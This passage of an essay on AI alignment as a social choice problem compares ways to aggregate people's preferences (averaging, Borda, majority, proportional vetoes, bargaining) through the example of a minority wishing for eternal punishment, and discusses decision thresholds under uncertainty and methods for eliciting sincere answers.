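Another weakness of averaging is that people can pull the result toward their own view by exaggerating. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, someone who thinks a chatbot's reply deserves a 3 expects two others to give it a 6. By answering 0, they lower the average from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions, people also can't gain by lying if the AI takes a separate vote on each decision, or if one randomly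 chosen person decides everything. Even if everyone answers honestly, though, the random choice could let Martin decide everything.

An AI could try to add up how strongly people feel instead of how much they ask for. If each of 12 supporters would gain 10 units of satisfaction from hell and each of 88 opponents would lose 1, the total favours hell by 120 to 88. The usual training data can't show whether supporters feel more strongly than opponents. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between two passionate halves. The sum also leaves out the people in hell. If their pain counts in full, a net gain of 32 units can't outweigh an eternity of it. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare while capping the harm to any person or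 group, which would rule out hell as long as the AI measures the welfare of the people in it.

Majority voting looks safe here only because Martin is in the minority. In the Pakistani sample of the survey about hell, just over half agreed with the question on its own. The result also depends on how the ballot divides the options. Conitzer and colleagues imagine diners who prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one by 52% to 48%. If the ballot lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately, its supporters split their votes and the Indian restaurant wins. Similarly, if Martin's opponents split evenly between eight harmless plans, each plan gets 11 votes and hell wins with 12.

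Standard training comes closer to the Borda count, which scores each answer by how often people prefer it to a random alternative. Halpern and colleagues note that this method favours answers most people find acceptable over polarising ones. Hell would score badly. But Borda scores also shift when the list contains several versions of the same answer.

### Bargains, shares and vetoes

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that bargaining can leave everyone better off than a winner-takes-all fight. The research organisation Forethought is hopeful about this, and its *Convergence and Compromise* describes partial agreement about ethics, combined with trade between those who still disagree, as the most likely route to a mostly great future. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* recommends spreading power widely, because more people can then pool resources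 for goals they share, but accepts that this fails if they share none.

But Martin may see any offer as a bribe, and some values can't coexist. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that no arrangement could satisfy both the Nazis and the Jews they wanted to eliminate. People probably also believe fanatics' threats more readily than their promises. If Martin's group threatened to build something worse unless it got a small hell, the bargain might include that hell. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that such threats could destroy much of the future's value, or even make the future worse than nothing.

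Proportional shares avoid the need to agree. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a version in which one person, unsure which moral theory is right, divides donations according to their confidence in each. They say philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. This is sensible when the worst result is a wasted grant, but Althaus and Harris point out that fanatics with just 1% of the accessible universe could still cause astronomical suffering. A share is safe only if there are limits on how the owner may use it.

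Vetoes set such limits. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options a society should permit, leaving the choice among them for later. One of its rules gives every group blocking power in proportion to its size. A group with a fraction *s* of the population can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all rank more than a fraction 1 − *s* of the options above it.

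The rule protects even a small minority. If the numbers were reversed, so that 88 people wanted hell and 12 didn't, the 12 could still block it. With ten possible plans, they would put hell last and so rank 90% of the plans above it, which is more than the threshold of 88% (1 − 0.12). In the original case, Martin's group could block the plan it hated most, such as closing every prison, but it couldn't make anyone build hell.

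But this protection depends on how many plans are listed. With eight plans instead of ten, the 12 opponents would rank only 87.5% of them above hell and would lose their veto, so whoever writes the list has a lot of power. Dong and colleagues' framework also allows a society to approve nothing, in which case an AI would need a default.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives (2026)* recommends a practical use for a similar veto in the "Habermas machine", the language model that drafted statements for divided groups in Britain. The paper objects that a standard majoritarian voting rule can override a minority to please even a slight majority, which conflicts with the aim of finding common ground.

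### When the two mistakes are unequal

An AI can make two mistakes about Martin's answer. It can act on a wish he doesn't really have, or put off a wish he does have. Call the costs of these mistakes *H* and *D*, and let *q* be the chance that he means it. Acting is better than waiting only if

*q* > *H* / (*H* + *D*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *q* has to be above 50%. If acting wrongly is 99 times as bad, *q* has to be above 99%. In the illustrative survey, the chance that an endorser means it was 70% with the lower error rate and 19% with the higher one, both far below 99%. The formula also understates the case against acting on Martin's answer, because it counts no harm when he is sincere, although the people in his hell would suffer just as much.

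Waiting makes sense while the AI can still learn something. It could ask Martin again next year, or find out what he means by "evil". If no new evidence could change the decision, the delay amounts to a refusal, and the designers should defend it as one, for example by arguing that no wish can justify eternal torture.

Critics can object that this kind of caution lets designers override the public. A company could label any unwelcome opinion as noisy, call its consequences irreversible and wait indefinitely. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether people could abuse corrections for human error to remove inconvenient feedback. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that danger also comes from confident, systematic worldviews that their followers consider rational and benevolent. The reader cites the killing of 500,000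 to 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, with Western encouragement and intelligence support.

This serious objection is strongest when designers can decide case by case. They could instead publish the rule in advance, limit it to severe and irreversible harm to others, and apply it to their own wishes too. Dong and colleagues also require that people can identify which voters or which better option caused a society to rule something out. If a company blocked a plan and could point to neither, the public would know to blame the company. Even with these limits, the designers would still decide what counts as severe harm, so courts or legislatures would be better placed than the company to make that decision.

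Another objection is that doing nothing can also be irreversible. People die while an AI waits, and an extinction it fails to prevent is as permanent as any hell. Even a ban that most people support could block something very good. Forethought suggests that the best goods of all might be banned, and compares this to laws against psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as banning the best things money can buy.

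But the inequality doesn't always favour waiting. Suppose people say they want a new system for detecting pandemics. Building it wastes some money if they don't mean it, but waiting could lead to millions of deaths if they do. When *D* is 99 times as large as *H*, the AI should build the system even if there is only a 2% chance that they mean it. People could abuse this low threshold, since anyone can claim that their project prevents extinction. And if someone proposes to prevent extinction by giving one government permanent control of everything, both mistakes could be enormous and irreversible. The formula then gives little guidance, and it is better to look for a plan that reduces the risk without making the control permanent.

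### Getting better answers

Researchers can give some answers real consequences by carrying out a few at random. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, for example, each of a subject's own later choices had a 1 in 52 chance of determining the bonus. Ellis and Huang also didn't tell subjects that these choices would be used to score the AI, so that nobody would try to match their earlier instructions. To study preferences about extinction, researchers could tell 1,000 people that one of them will decide how to divide $50,000 between pandemic prevention and a local hospital. If that person could also keep some of the money, the experiment would measure how much people would give up as well as which cause they favor.

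Nobody can ethically test preferences about eternal punishment with real stakes, and pretending to do so would be deceptive and probably wouldn't convince participants. But people could divide real money between support for victims' families and a lawful campaign for longer sentences. Their choices would be evidence of their preferences about ordinary punishment, but only weak evidence of their preferences about hell.

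Repeated questioning is cheaper and raises fewer ethical problems. In the illustrative survey, 12% endorse eternal punishment whether the true share is 10.5% or 2.9%. If people's errors are independent each time, about 6.9% would endorse it twice if the true share is 10.5%, and 2.8% if it is 2.9%, so a second interview could distinguish the two cases. It wouldn't identify people who always pick the last option, or who affirm their faith in the same words each time. Response times might reveal some of the people who always pick the last option, but the survey about hell didn't record times for each question. Asking each person for more than one comparison can also help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person reveal enough about how preferences vary for an AI to give more weight to the people who would be worst off.

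Researchers can use deliberation to test whether an attitude survives counterarguments. One group could hear from murder victims' families and then from a prison psychologist, while another group hears them in the opposite order. If the groups reach very different opinions, the AI should not trust either result very much. Participants need to know who chose the speakers and must be free to keep their original opinions.

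People send a costly signal that they care about something when they give up time or money for it. A week of volunteering for a campaign against nuclear weapons is better evidence of concern than ticking a box, although it is easier for someone with savings and no children. Costly signals have a worse problem when the wish is dangerous, because fanatics are sometimes willing to die for their cause and so would pass almost any test of sincerity. An AI that gave people more influence because they had sacrificed more would give power to the people Althaus and Harris worry about.

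Reversible trials could show whether people still want something after living with it. They suit questions about power best, because extinction can't be reversed and even a short trial of hell would mean torturing someone. A city could let an AI system manage its traffic or housing list for six months, with a human committee able to end the trial early, and then ask residents whether they want to continue. But a trial of power may show its holder at their best, since a leader who hopes to stay has good reason to behave well until the trial ends. Someone else must therefore be able to enforce the end date.
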